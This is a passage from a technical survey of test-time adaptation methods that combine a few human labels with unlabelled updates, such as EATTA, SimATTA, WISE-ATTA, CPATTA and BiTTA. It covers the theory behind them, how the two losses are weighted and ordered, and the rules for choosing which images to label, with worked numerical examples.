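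An interaction is also harder to measure than a single accuracy, because it is calculated from four accuracies. If their errors are independent and each has a standard error of half a point, the interaction has a standard error of one point. At that precision, the 1.2-point interaction estimated earlier from Luo and colleagues' results on Office-Home would be hard to distinguish from zero.

### Unlabelled inputs find the regions, labels name them

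The most intuitive argument that the two reinforce each other is that they do different jobs. Suppose fog moves the features of buses and lorries to new positions, where they form two separate clouds. Thousands of unlabelled images are enough to find the clouds, but a few labels are needed to show which one contains the buses. If 80% of the images in one cloud are buses, a single label from it identifies the cloud correctly 80% of the time, a majority vote over five labels 94% of the time, and a vote over eleven 99% of the time.

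Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008), in *Unlabeled data*, worked out when this division of labour helps. They assume that the inputs fall into regions and that the correct answer varies smoothly within each region. Their learner puts two points in the same region if a chain of closely spaced unlabelled points connects them without a jump in density. It then predicts within each region using only that region's labels.

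Whether this beats learning from labels alone depends on the gap between regions. With n labelled points in d dimensions, the typical spacing between them is about n^(−1/d), and the same formula gives the spacing of the m unlabelled points. In a square with sides of length 1, ten labelled points are about 0.32 apart and a million unlabelled points about 0.001 apart. Leaving out constants and logarithms, there are three cases:

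- With a gap of 0.5, the labelled points already reveal the two regions, so unlabelled data add nothing.
- With a gap of 0.1, only the unlabelled points reveal the regions, so unlabelled data help.
- With a gap of 0.0001, neither sample reveals them.

Unlabelled data also help when the regions overlap widely, because the overlap shows up as a change in density.

When unlabelled data helps, the gain can be large. Suppose the data fall into two separate regions with different majority classes. If a learner knows the regions, its error falls exponentially with the number of labels n, but if it must find them from labels, its error can fall only as n^(−1/d), where d is the number of dimensions. However, the unlabelled sample must be very large. The guarantees that Singh and colleagues give for predicting a continuous quantity require the number of unlabelled examples m to be much larger than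 n^(2d). With ten labels, n^(2d) is 10⁴ in two dimensions and 10²⁰ in ten. Image features have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the argument can apply only if the classes differ along a few of them.

This analysis includes neither drift nor a source model. A deployed model already assigns a class to each region, and the accuracy of those assignments determines whether labels and unlabelled data reinforce each other. Suppose an unlabelled update assigns every image in the bus cloud the class that the source model predicts most often there, and that labels alone would bring accuracy on the cloud to 80%.

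| Accuracy on the bus cloud (%) | No update | Unlabelled only | Labelled only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model mostly predicts "bus" | 70 | 100 | 80 | 100 | −10 |
| Source model mostly predicts "lorry" | 30 | 0 | 80 | 100 | +50 |

If the source model classifies most of a cluster correctly, the unlabelled update corrects the rest and labels add nothing. If the model misclassifies most of the cluster, the update alone makes the errors worse, but a few labels let it spread the correct class to the whole cluster. In the model of Garg and colleagues, self-training similarly succeeds only after contrastive pretraining has improved the first pseudo-labels. The two methods are therefore most likely to reinforce each other under severe drift, provided the features still separate the classes.

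### When the two gradients agree

Sun and colleagues offer a different argument, about single gradient steps. Their theorem covers the two losses of test-time training, the main loss l_m and the self-supervised loss l_s. It makes four assumptions:

- The main loss is convex in the parameters.
- The main loss is β-smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters.
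- Neither loss has a gradient longer than G.
- The inner product of the two gradients, ⟨∇l_m, ∇l_s⟩, exceeds some positive number ε.

One step on the self-supervised loss with learning rate η = ε/(βG²) then lowers the main loss for that input. The reasoning starts from an inequality that holds for any smooth loss:

l_m(θ − η∇l_s) ≤ l_m(θ) − η⟨∇l_m, ∇l_s⟩ + (η²β/2)‖∇l_s‖²

With this learning rate, the inner-product term lowers the right-hand side by more than ε²/(βG²), and the last term raises it by at most half that amount. The main loss therefore falls by more than ε²/(2βG²). This step of the proof uses smoothness but not convexity, so the non-convexity of deep networks is not the main obstacle. The practical difficulties are that β is unknown for real networks and that the guarantee covers only one gradient update, after which both gradients change.

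Sun and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small linear network. For example, suppose an input has two features, both equal to 1. The main head uses only the first feature, so it predicts 1, and the correct answer is 2. The self-supervised head weights the features 0.6 and 0.8, so it predicts 1.4, and its known target is 2. A gradient step of size 0.5 on the self-supervised loss raises the features to 1.18 and 1.24. The main prediction rises to 1.18, and the main loss, half the squared error, falls from 0.50 to 0.34.

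If the self-supervised head's first weight is instead −0.6 and its known answer is 0.8, its prediction is 0.2, again 0.6 too low, but the step now lowers the first feature to 0.82 and the main loss rises to 0.70. The two heads were wrong in the same direction in both cases, but the second step did harm because their weights on the first feature have opposite signs.

The theorem fits results from deep networks. Sun and colleagues took 75 versions of a test set, covering 15 corruptions at five severities each, and compared the average inner product of the gradients with the improvement in test error. The correlation was 0.93 for test-time training that resets after each image and 0.89 for the online version. These figures are for rotation prediction. Computing the main gradient required the true labels.

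A deployed model has no labels for most of its inputs, but a few labelled target inputs could give an estimate. The operator would:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss on the labelled inputs, for the layers that both tasks share.
2. Compute the gradient of the unlabelled loss on the current batch, for the same layers.
3. Take the inner product, and skip the unlabelled step if the result is negative.

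The number of labels needed to find the sign of the inner product depends on how much it varies between inputs. If its average is as large as its standard deviation, four labels give the right sign about 98% of the time, assuming roughly normal errors. If its average is only a fifth of its standard deviation, 16 labels give the right sign 79% of the time, and reaching 98% takes about 100. The model must also not have trained on these labels, because once it fits a labelled input, the gradient there is close to zero and carries no information about the next step.

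The derivation does not depend on l_s being self-supervised, so it also covers entropy minimisation. In the earlier example of a vehicle in fog, the model gave "bus" a probability of 0.7. The inner product of the entropy push and the labelled push on the three class scores is +0.14 if the vehicle is a bus and −0.33 if it is a lorry. So for entropy minimisation, measuring agreement comes close to checking whether the prediction was right. The rotation-prediction gradient, however, can agree with the main gradient even when the class prediction is wrong.

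When the gradients of the unlabelled and labelled losses agree, an unlabelled step will help, but it may not add to the gains from the labelled step. If the two gradients point in exactly the same direction, the steps correct the same mistakes and can replace each other. The unlabelled step then has the advantage that the model can take it on every input, including those without labels.

### SimATTA's bound on target error

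The theory behind SimATTA is closer to the question of combining data. It adapts a result from *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009), which studies how to train on many labelled source examples and a few labelled target ones. One of its examples is a spam filter trained on many people's email for a new user who has marked a few messages by hand.

Gui and colleagues consider two-class problems and a model that minimises a weighted training error. The gap between the model's target error and the lowest target error possible for that family of models is, with high probability, at most

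w₀A + B √( w₀²/λ₀ + (1 − w₀)²/(1 − λ₀) )

The symbols have these meanings:

- w₀ is the weight on source data, or on the confident images that SimATTA uses in their place.
- λ₀ is the share of the training sample that these data make up. The labelled target images make up the rest.
- A is the size of the shift.
- B is the sampling error, which falls as the total sample grows.

A high w₀ makes the bound more sensitive to the shift, and a low w₀ makes the model depend on the small labelled sample. Part of A is a distance between source and target inputs, which can be estimated from unlabelled data alone. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues estimate it by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The more accurate the classifier, the larger the distance. Another part of A is the lowest combined error that any single model in the family can reach on the source and the target,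 and estimating it requires target labels.

Suppose 90% of the sample is source-like (λ₀ = 0.9) and B = 0.1. The table gives the bound for a small shift and a larger one, with the same total sample size in every row.

| | A = 0.1 | A = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No target labels (w₀ = λ₀ = 1) | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| All the weight on target labels (w₀ = 0) | 0.316 | 0.316 |
| Weight equal to the share (w₀ = 0.9) | 0.190 | 0.370 |
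| Best weight | 0.185, at w₀ ≈ 0.81 | 0.314, at w₀ ≈ 0.28 |

With the small shift, the best choice stays close to the source data and the labels improve the bound only a little. With the larger shift, the source-like images add little to the labels, lowering the bound only from 0.316 to 0.314. Minimising the bound gives the source-like images zero weight when A is at least B/√(1 − λ₀), which is the bound for the labelled images alone (0.316 here).

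These optima come from minimising the bound directly. The closed formula that Gui and colleagues print for the best weight appears to lack a factor of λ₀(1 − λ₀). With A = 0.1 it gives a weight of −0.15, which is impossible. The minimum is at

w₀ = λ₀ − Aλ₀(1 − λ₀) / √(B² − A²λ₀(1 − λ₀))

as long as A is below the threshold above.

Gui and colleagues also trained models on 2,000 PACS images, varying the share and the weight. For each share, the weight with the lowest test loss was slightly below the share, as the bound predicts.

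Their main theorem states that labelling some target inputs always allows a smaller upper bound on error than labelling none. This is because setting w₀ = λ₀ makes the square root 1 and the bound λ₀A + B, which is less than A + B whenever λ₀ is below 1. The theorem doesn't prove that labelled and unlabelled updates reinforce each other, because it only compares labels with no labels and has no term for what a model might learn about the target from unlabelled inputs. It also compares only upper bounds, and a smaller bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error.

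The bound also assumes a sample size at least on the scale of the model's complexity, as Gui and colleagues acknowledge. They measure complexity by the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the family of models can label in every possible way. Even with a VC dimension of 10, reaching B = 0.1 at 95% confidence takes about 22,000 examples, of which 2,200 would need target labels if λ₀ = 0.9. SimATTA used a few hundred labels on PACS, and the VC dimension of a whole ResNet is far higher than 10. Gui and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning behaves like training a much simpler model, but that is an assumption.

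### When the boundary isn't where the gap is

Dividing the work between unlabelled updates and a labelled sample depends on a link between where the inputs lie and what their labels are. Entropy minimisation assumes that inputs in the same dense group share a label. According to Corrales and Ríos Insua, it pushes the boundary between classes away from these groups, and it works in test-time adaptation because the source model's boundary already fits well.

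Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008), in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, show that placing the boundary where inputs are sparsest can be wrong even when each class forms a single cluster. In one example with one-dimensional inputs, class A follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and class B follows one with mean 4 and standard deviation 2. The best boundary is at about 1.7 and misclassifies 8.5% of inputs. The inputs are sparsest at about 2.4, and a boundary there misclassifies 10.7%. (The paper reports 0.17 and 0.21, the sums of the two classes' error rates.) In another example, a boundary at the sparsest point has twice the lowest possible error. If the two classes have means 0 and 2 and both have standard deviation 1, the best boundary is where the inputs are densest.

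No amount of unlabelled data fixes this, because more data only gives a more precise estimate of the sparsest point. A modest labelled sample would give a better boundary, so in this case the unlabelled update can undo part of the improvement from the labels.

### Two rules, one stream

Unlabelled data are even less use when the labelling rule itself is in doubt. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) considers a learner with labelled source data and unlabelled target data. It constructs two target tasks with the same inputs and opposite correct labels, both consistent with everything the learner has seen. The learner's error rates on the two tasks add up to 100%, so for any method there is a task on which its error is at least one half with probability at least one half. This holds under pure covariate shift, and even when the source and target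 inputs are almost indistinguishable to the family of classifiers.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* gives another pair of tasks, in which a method uses unlabelled target data to give more weight to the source examples that most resemble the target inputs. This cuts the target error from 100% to nearly zero in one task but raises it from zero to nearly 100% in the other. The source data and the unlabelled target data are the same in both tasks, so the learner can't tell from them which result to expect. A single target label would tell the two tasks apart, because all the target inputs within a task share one label.

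Concept shift produces this situation directly. The revised moderation policy that Lu, Li and colleagues tested changed the grades of 20% of the posts, but a learner without new labels grades every post the same way under both policies. It therefore gets each regraded post wrong under at least one policy, so its error rates under the two add up to at least 20%.

An entropy update can also entrench the old rule. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only two grades and the model gives a post its old grade with probability 0.9, although the new policy has changed that grade. The score for the old grade is ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20. A label lowers this score by 0.90 times the learning rate, while an entropy step on a similar unlabelled post raises it by 2.20 × 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 0.20 times the learning rate. If all such posts share this score and count equally, five unlabelled posts outweigh one labelled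 post. With one label among 64 posts, the unlabelled posts raise the score about 14 times as much as the label lowers it.

Averaging each loss over its own posts would reverse that balance, to 0.90 against 0.20, so the weighting determines whether the labelled loss can outweigh the unlabelled one. A self-supervised objective would not push the model towards the old grade in this way, but it could not supply the new grade either.

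### When both correct the same mistakes

The updates can also fail to reinforce each other when each works well alone. For example, fog changes a feature channel's average, and either recomputing the normalisation statistics or fine-tuning the layer's shift parameter on labelled images can cancel that change. Whichever update comes first leaves the other little to correct, so the interaction is negative. It becomes more negative as the labelled sample gets large enough to cancel the change alone.

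For simple classifiers on a line and smoothly distributed inputs, Ben-David, Lu and Pál prove that even perfect knowledge of the input distribution reduces the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor, such as two, unless the learner also knows something about how the labels behave. They conjectured that a constant factor holds in general. The reduction can be larger under the strong assumption that each cluster has one best label, but they show it is at most a factor of about d, the number of dimensions. Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2013), in *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help*, challenged the belief that the reduction is marginal without assumptions about the labels.

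Under drift, unlabelled target data can replace some of the source labels. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner (2012) describe settings in which the total sample must grow without limit as the input space grows, but nearly all of it can be unlabelled target data, so the number of labelled source examples stays at its usual level. These results depend on strong assumptions about how the source and target are related, and the labels come from the source.

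If unlabelled data cut the number of labels needed by a constant factor, that would explain why their benefit fades as labels accumulate. Halving the number needed, for example, is equivalent to doubling the label budget, which can raise accuracy by several points at 100 labels but may hardly change it at 100,000.

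## How should the two signals be combined in one update?

In the example of the rewritten moderation policy, one label could outweigh the entropy updates only if we averaged each loss over its own posts. Every method that trains on both labelled and unlabelled data needs a rule for how much weight each loss gets, which update comes first, and which parameters each update may change.

### Weighting the two losses

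The simplest combination takes one gradient step on the weighted sum that Wang and Ding use:

L = γ₁ · CE(labelled inputs) + γ₂ · H(confident unlabelled inputs)

where CE is the cross-entropy and H the entropy. The confidence filter is the same as ETA's. *Few Clicks Suffice* (2023), a paper on labelling every pixel of an image, starts from a plain version of this sum. People label some of the pixels, and the model takes a single joint step per image to save time.

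If the two signals have equal weights, the labelled gradient is much larger than the unlabelled one, and the model overfits to the one labelled image. The model is already confident about the unlabelled inputs, so their entropy can fall only a little, but it has probably misclassified the image chosen for labelling. In a two-class model, the entropy gradient for one input never exceeds about 0.22, while the gradient from a label on a misclassified input is always at least 0.5.

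EATTA weights each loss by the norm (length) of the other's gradient. If g_l is the gradient of the labelled loss and g_u that of the unlabelled loss, then

γ₁ = 2‖g_u‖ / (‖g_l‖ + ‖g_u‖)

γ₂ = 2‖g_l‖ / (‖g_l‖ + ‖g_u‖)

The weights always add up to 2, as in the plain sum, and they make the two contributions equally long.

For example, take two inputs for which a two-class model gives the wrong class a probability of 0.6, and suppose a person labels one of them. The labelled input has a gradient of 0.6 with respect to the score. The unlabelled one has an entropy gradient of 0.097, as calculated earlier. The weights are γ₁ ≈ 0.28 and γ₂ ≈ 1.72, so both contributions become about 0.17. (The filter would in fact skip this unlabelled input. An input that passes, with a top probability of 0.99, has a gradient of only 0.045.)

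The raw weights can change sharply from batch to batch. If the model already gives the next labelled image's true class a probability of 0.98, the labelled gradient is only 0.02, and the raw γ₁ jumps to 1.66 even though the label adds almost no information. EATTA therefore uses a running average that keeps 80% of the previous weight, so γ₁ rises from 0.28 to only about 0.56.

The ablation below gives the percentage error of a ResNet-50 with one label per batch. "Balancing" means using the gradient weights with smoothing, and "chosen label" means picking the image to label by EATTA's selection rule rather than at random.

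| | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 59.6 | 54.9 | 66.9 |
| Chosen label | 57.3 | 52.6 | 65.5 |
| Balancing | 54.7 | 53.5 | 65.4 |
| Both | 53.8 | 51.5 | 64.3 |

On ImageNet-C, balancing cuts the error by 4.9 points and choosing the label cuts it by 2.3. Choosing the label helps more on ImageNet-R, and the two help about equally on ImageNet-K. Of the three, only ImageNet-C has a shift that keeps changing.

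In their other tables, Wang and Ding report an error of 60.6% for the plain baseline on ImageNet-C, one point higher than in the ablation, and don't explain the difference. Their test of the smoothing also probably contains a mistake, because the row with no smoothing lists 57.3%, which is the ablation's error with no balancing at all. The ablation's error without smoothing is 55.8%, so smoothing improves the full method by 2.0 points, not 3.5.

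Weighting should matter less as the number of labels grows, because one image no longer determines the labelled gradient. Consistent with this, EATTA's lead over the plain baseline on ImageNet-C shrinks from 6.8 points with one label per batch to 2.9 with three and 1.7 with five, although these figures include the effect of choosing which images to label.

Balancing makes the contributions equal in size but ignores their direction. In the worked example, the label lowers the score of the wrong class and the entropy step raises it. If both inputs depend on the same score, the balanced contributions cancel and the model learns nothing, whereas the plain sum would have moved the score 0.50 in the right direction. The contributions also cancel with the rewritten policy, where the averaged gradients were 0.90 for the label and 0.20 for the entropy. Balancing turns both into about 0.33, so the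 model keeps the old rule. EATTA therefore depends on its confidence filter to make the unlabelled gradient mostly right. The filter could plausibly do this for fog and noise, but not for concept shift.

EATTA scored much lower when another group reran it. In *CPATTA*, Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested it with a ResNet-18 and at most 300 labels. Its accuracy was 67.9% on PACS and 45.9% on VLCS, about the same as TENT with as many random labels (67.7% and 47.9%). Wang and Ding had reported 77.9% on PACS, with three labels per batch. The rerun doesn't refute their result, because researchers seldom tune a rival's method as carefully as their own, but the evidence for balancing comes largely from one paper.

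### Other weightings

WISE-ATTA (Huzaifa et al.) instead favours the labelled loss, with fixed weights of 0.9 for that loss and 0.1 for the entropy. With these weights, the two inputs in the worked example would contribute 0.54 and 0.0097, a ratio of 56 to 1. WISE-ATTA nevertheless has a slightly lower error than EATTA on ImageNet-C. But the methods also choose labels differently and change different parameters, and neither paper tests the other's weights, so the comparison doesn't show which weighting is better.

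Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Adaptation with Binary Feedback*, found that the weight hardly mattered. In their setting, a person says only whether the model's prediction is right or wrong. Their method, BiTTA, asks about three images in each batch of 64 and stores the answers. Its loss has three parts:

- It raises the probability of stored predictions that the person confirmed.
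- It lowers the probability of stored predictions that the person rejected.
- It trains on the model's own prediction for an unlabelled image, if that prediction agrees with the average of several runs in which random parts of the network are switched off.

The third part is pseudo-labelling, not a self-supervised objective. When Lee and colleagues varied its weight and kept the feedback weight fixed, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and PACS barely changed. One likely reason is that BiTTA averages the feedback loss over a store of up to 64 confirmed and 64 rejected predictions, so no single image dominates.

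On CIFAR-10-C without resets, the paper reports accuracy of 58.9% with feedback only, 82.6% with unlabelled updates only and 87.2% with both. BiTTA recomputes the normalisation statistics from each batch, so the appropriate baseline is the model that does only that, which scored 78.4%. Relative to that baseline, feedback alone lost 19.5 points, unlabelled updates alone gained 4.2, and the combination gained 8.8. The combined effect is about 24 points higher than the sum of the two separate effects.

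That figure is large because feedback alone did so much damage. The loss on rejected predictions may be responsible, because it falls without limit as the probability of the rejected class approaches zero, so the gradient never fades. A rejection also doesn't indicate which class is right. The unlabelled updates would then help by keeping the other predictions stable. With ordinary labels, cross-entropy levels off once the model gives the correct class a high probability, so the result doesn't carry over directly to methods that use full labels.

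### Which update comes first

EATTA, SimATTA and BiTTA train on both signals together. Luo and colleagues' few-shot method goes through all its labels before the unlabelled stream begins. CPATTA also puts labels first, but within each batch. Like SimATTA, it keeps one store of labelled images and one of pseudo-labelled images, and it updates the model in two stages:

θ′ = θ − η_H ∇L_H(θ)

θ_new = θ′ − η_M ∇L_M(θ′)

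L_H is the cross-entropy on the human labels and L_M the cross-entropy on the pseudo-labels. The human-label stage uses learning rate η_H, and the pseudo-label stage uses η_M. Shi and colleagues intend the human labels to determine the main correction and the pseudo-labels to extend it.

They also replaced the two stages with one joint update and kept the label budget the same. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the stream as it arrived.

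| | PACS | VLCS | Tiny-ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One joint update | 69.5 | 57.0 | 28.3 |
| Labels first, then pseudo-labels | 75.3 | 65.0 | 34.8 |
| Labels first, but random images labelled | 68.2 | 55.6 | 32.0 |

The joint update lowers accuracy by 5.7 to 8.0 points. This drop is nearly as large as the one from labelling random images on PACS and VLCS, and larger on Tiny-ImageNet-C.

These gains may not come from the order of the stages. The two-stage version takes two steps per round where the joint version takes one, and it has a separate learning rate for each loss. If the learning rates are small, order should hardly matter. The first stage affects the second only by changing its gradient. To a first approximation, that change is proportional to η_H, so its effect on the parameters is proportional to η_H × η_M. The labelled stage doesn't improve the pseudo-labels, because CPATTA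 has already stored them. Shi and colleagues did not also run the pseudo-label stage first with the same two learning rates, which is needed to test the effect of order.

Order can matter more for entropy minimisation, because its target is the current prediction. Suppose the two inputs from the worked example share one score and both losses use a step size of 1. The probability of the wrong class starts at 0.60.

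| Order | Probability of the wrong class afterwards |
|---|---|
| Label, then entropy | 0.44 |
| Entropy, then label | 0.47 |
| Both in one step | 0.48 |

With the labelled step first, the wrong class's probability drops to 0.45, below one half, so the entropy step favours the correct class. In the other two cases, the entropy step works against the label. This advantage depends on the labelled step being large enough to change the prediction. At half the step size, the labelled step leaves the wrong class at 0.53, and the entropy step raises it again.

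WISE-ATTA does the reverse, adapting the normalisation layers first and then using the label to correct the classifier head. This order makes sense if the two updates serve different purposes, since a head fitted to the old features would be slightly out of date once the normalisation layers had changed them. Huzaifa and colleagues don't compare it with the opposite order. Of the three possible comparisons between orders, only labels first against a joint update has a published test here, and that test also changed the learning rates.

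In practice people take time to answer, so a label may arrive after many unlabelled updates. Huzaifa and colleagues simulated this by labelling half the batches and delaying each label by up to 200 batches. On ImageNet-K, the error of a ResNet-50 rose from 64.6% without delay to 66.2% with the longest delay. A vision transformer's error rose from 58.0% to 93.0%, compared with 66.8% when it had no labels. The late labels were still correct, because an image's class does not change over time. Huzaifa and colleagues suggest that the model had changed too much between requesting the labels and receiving them. BiTTA lost little accuracy when feedback came late, but it was tested on a different dataset.

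### Which parameters each update changes

Many later methods copy TENT and update only the normalisation layers, because this is stable. Huzaifa and colleagues argue that this restriction wastes labels. A label gives reliable information about the boundary between classes, but updating only the normalisation layers limits how far that information can correct the boundary.

In an experiment with only one label per selected batch, the normalisation step was followed by a cross-entropy step on one part of the network at a time. Changing only the head gave the most stable results across networks and datasets. In the vision transformer, changing the middle blocks gave widely varying results that were often worse than changing the head. In the ResNet-50, the error rose sharply when the cross-entropy step changed the later blocks.

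The algebra of the head suggests why. The head multiplies an image's features f by a set of weights for each class. One labelled step with learning rate η changes the score of class c on another image, with features f′, by

η (y_c − p_c)(f · f′)

where y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and p_c is the model's probability for class c. The change is large for images with similar features and small for images with very different ones. A label for a foggy bus therefore mainly affects other images that look like foggy buses to the network. A step that changes a middle layer alters the features of every image, on the evidence of one example.

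This seems to conflict with the surgical fine-tuning experiments, in which retraining the first block worked best on corrupted images. Those experiments used a small labelled set instead of one label per step, and had no unlabelled update. In WISE-ATTA, the normalisation layers adapt to changes such as a paler or noisier image before the label arrives, so the early layers may need less correction. A team with several hundred labels could reasonably choose to update different layers from a team that receives labels one at a time.

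Which parameters each loss updates also affects the weighting. If the labelled loss updated only the head and the entropy loss updated only the normalisation layers, no parameter would receive both gradients. With plain gradient descent, γ₁ and γ₂ would then just scale two separate learning rates. This may partly explain why WISE-ATTA can give the labelled loss nine times the weight without the overfitting that Wang and Ding saw.

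The model can also skip the unlabelled update on batches without a label. With one batch in five labelled, this raised WISE-ATTA's average error by only 0.1 points, but the effect varied by model and dataset. For a ResNet-50, skipping raised the error on ImageNet-R from 53.4% to 53.8% but lowered it on ImageNet-K from 66.2% to 65.7%. For the vision transformer, it raised the error on the same datasets by 0.3 and 0.1 points.

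A ResNet-50 with batch normalisation can still recompute its statistics on the skipped batches, which would be a hidden unlabelled update. The transformer normalises each image separately, so it can't make this correction, yet it still lost almost no accuracy. On a stream with a single shift, an operator can therefore skip the gradient step on four batches out of five.

### Gradients that pull in opposite directions

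Sun and colleagues' theorem, described earlier, guarantees an improvement only when the gradients of the unlabelled and main losses agree. In the TENT paper, Wang and colleagues similarly warned that too much progress on a self-supervised task such as rotation prediction could interfere with classification, so the designer has to balance the two. They favoured entropy because it depends directly on the class predictions and so, they argued, needs no such balancing. EATTA's results show that entropy also needs balancing once labels enter the loss.

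*CTA* (2025) tested the concern for self-supervised objectives by comparing its own method with a Y-shaped network like the one in test-time training, using the same self-supervised task for both. During test-time updates, the Y-shaped network's features drifted further from those its frozen classifier had learnt to use. CTA aligns the self-supervised features with the classifier's features before the target stream arrives, so the alignment needs no target labels. Its test-time updates then moved the features closer to the classifier's.

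Training a model on its own output can also create conflict. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026) studied language models that keep updating their weights on text, including text they have generated. It compared the gradient from a generated passage with the gradient from the next real passage using cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they are opposite.

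| Model size (parameters) | No earlier updates during use | After training on its own text |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | −0.005 | −0.093 |
| 760 million | −0.004 | −0.103 |

The gradients from real and generated text were almost unrelated at first and became opposed once the model had been learning from its own text. In the same model states, gradients from two real passages had a positive average cosine, so the conflict was specific to the generated text. The more the gradients conflicted before an update, the more that update raised the loss on the next real passage. A pseudo-label is also the model's own output, so the same could happen in an image classifier, but this experiment did not test one.

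One remedy is to remove only the conflicting part of the unlabelled gradient. If g_u · g_l is negative, the method replaces g_u with

g_u − (g_u · g_l / ‖g_l‖²) g_l

and leaves the labelled gradient alone. In the earlier example of a vehicle in fog, the entropy step changes the scores for bus, lorry and tram by +0.31, −0.16 and −0.15. If a similar image has the label "lorry", the labelled step changes them by −0.70, +0.80 and −0.10. After the projection, the entropy step becomes +0.11, +0.07 and −0.18. It no longer works against the label, and it still lowers the score for tram, which both steps agree on.

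*AcrossVAM2.0* (2026) uses a one-sided projection of this kind in video generation, where an extra loss on the movement of tracked points competes with the main training loss. Over the last 100 training steps, the two gradients conflicted in 41%, 58% and 53% of updates in three runs, although their average cosine was within 0.004 of zero. Conflicts can therefore be frequent even when the average is near zero, and a fixed weight chosen from that average would not account for them. With the projection, the model kept an improvement in tracking while its scores on six measures of video quality stayed close to those of a matched control.

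The projection shortens the unlabelled gradient very little unless the two gradients conflict strongly. The length of the removed part is the unlabelled gradient's length times the absolute cosine between the two, so a cosine of −0.1 removes a part one-tenth as long as the gradient. With one label per batch, the labelled gradient is also noisy. Averaging over stored labelled images would reduce the noise, but the model has already trained on them, so their gradients may be close to zero. EATTA, WISE-ATTA, CPATTA and BiTTA all combine their two signals without checking whether the gradients agree.

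## Which inputs should be labelled, and when?

A method that gets one label per batch of 64 images has to choose which image to label before it has any true labels for that batch. If its labelling budget doesn't cover every batch, it must also decide which batches to skip without seeing later ones.

### Four ways to choose an image

Active learning is the study of which examples to label. Its traditional rule is to choose the input the model is least sure of, which may be the one with the highest entropy, the lowest top probability, or the smallest margin (the gap between the two highest class probabilities). This rule is based on the assumption that the model learns most from the images it finds hardest.

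SimATTA's clustering rule, which labels one image from each new group of uncertain images, assumes that images with similar features share a label.

EATTA adds a little random noise ε to an image's features f and measures how much the probability of the predicted class ŷ changes:

diff = |p_ŷ(f) − p_ŷ(f + ε)|

Wang and Ding's method labels the image with the largest change, giving priority to predicted classes that are missing from its most recent labels. They assume that these sensitive images lie on the border between the source and target data, so they would contain new information but still be close enough to the source data for the model to learn from them quickly.

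WISE-ATTA labels the image with the largest drift, ‖p − p̄‖, where p is the model's class probabilities and p̄ is the probabilities from an anchor, a slowly averaged copy of the model. Each update averages the anchor's old weights with the model's current ones, giving the old weights 90% of the total, so the anchor mostly reflects the last ten or so versions of the model. This assumes that a label has the most effect where the prediction is still changing.

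Suppose the current model gives an image of a vehicle probabilities of 0.7 for bus, 0.2 for lorry and 0.1 for tram, and the anchor gives it 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The drift is √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42. If both models give another image a probability of one-third for each class, its entropy is as high as possible but its drift is zero, so WISE-ATTA would not select it for labelling.

EATTA also avoids the most uncertain images. Suppose the noise shifts each class score independently, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the model is split almost evenly between two classes, the top probability typically changes by about 0.035. The change is only about 0.005 if the top class has a probability of 0.05 and the rest is spread over hundreds of classes, and about 0.001 if the top class has a probability of 0.99. The rule therefore favours images for which the probability is split between a few classes. The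 formula doesn't measure distance to the source data, so describing these images as lying on the border between source and target is an interpretation.

### Comparing the rules

Wang and Ding tested different selection rules in EATTA, keeping its other components, including gradient balancing. The table gives the error in per cent for a ResNet-50 with one label per batch. The ImageNet-C results use the continual protocol.

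| Rule | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest entropy | 61.6 | 52.5 | 66.0 |
| Lowest top probability | 60.8 | 52.7 | 68.4 |
| Smallest margin | 59.8 | 51.8 | 65.1 |
| SimATTA's clustering | 55.4 | 52.8 | 67.5 |
| Random | 54.7 | 53.5 | 65.4 |
| EATTA's rule | 53.8 | 51.5 | 64.3 |

An uncertainty rule that fails on one kind of shift can work well on another. On ImageNet-C, all three uncertainty rules do at least 5 points worse than choosing inputs at random. They also do worse than ETA, which reaches 56.9% with no labels. On ImageNet-R, the same three rules beat random choice, and the smallest-margin rule comes within 0.3 points of EATTA.

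EATTA beats random choice by 0.9 points on ImageNet-C, 2.0 on ImageNet-R and 1.1 on ImageNet-K. Part of this gain comes from its preference for classes without a recent label, which spreads the labels over more classes. With only the noise test, the errors are 54.3%, 51.7% and 64.9%, so the preference accounts for about half of the gain on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-K.

The test puts clustering at a disadvantage because it allows only one label per batch, leaving only one group to represent. SimATTA normally labels several images from a varied batch, stores them and trains on them repeatedly. Wang and Ding also found that the images clustering chose still had high entropy, because images that represent a distant target distribution are usually difficult.

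### Why the hardest images teach little in one step

Wang and Ding attribute the failure of the uncertainty rules to the number of training steps. Ordinary active learning trains on each labelled example many times, whereas EATTA takes one gradient step on a labelled image and then discards it.

Suppose the class scores are the parameters, and the model gives one image a probability of 0.55 for a wrong class and 0.40 for the correct one. A labelled step of size η raises the correct score by 0.60η and lowers the wrong one by 0.55η, which narrows the gap between them by 1.15η. The gap is ln(0.55/0.40) ≈ 0.32, so a step size of about 0.28 is enough to correct the prediction.

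Another image might have a much flatter prediction, with 0.05 for the top class, which is wrong, and 0.01 for the correct class. The gap in scores is ln 5 ≈ 1.61, and a step of size η closes it by only 1.04η, so correcting the prediction takes a step size of about 1.55, more than five times as large as in the previous example. A step of size 1 would raise the correct class from 0.010 to only about 0.027, still below the wrong class.

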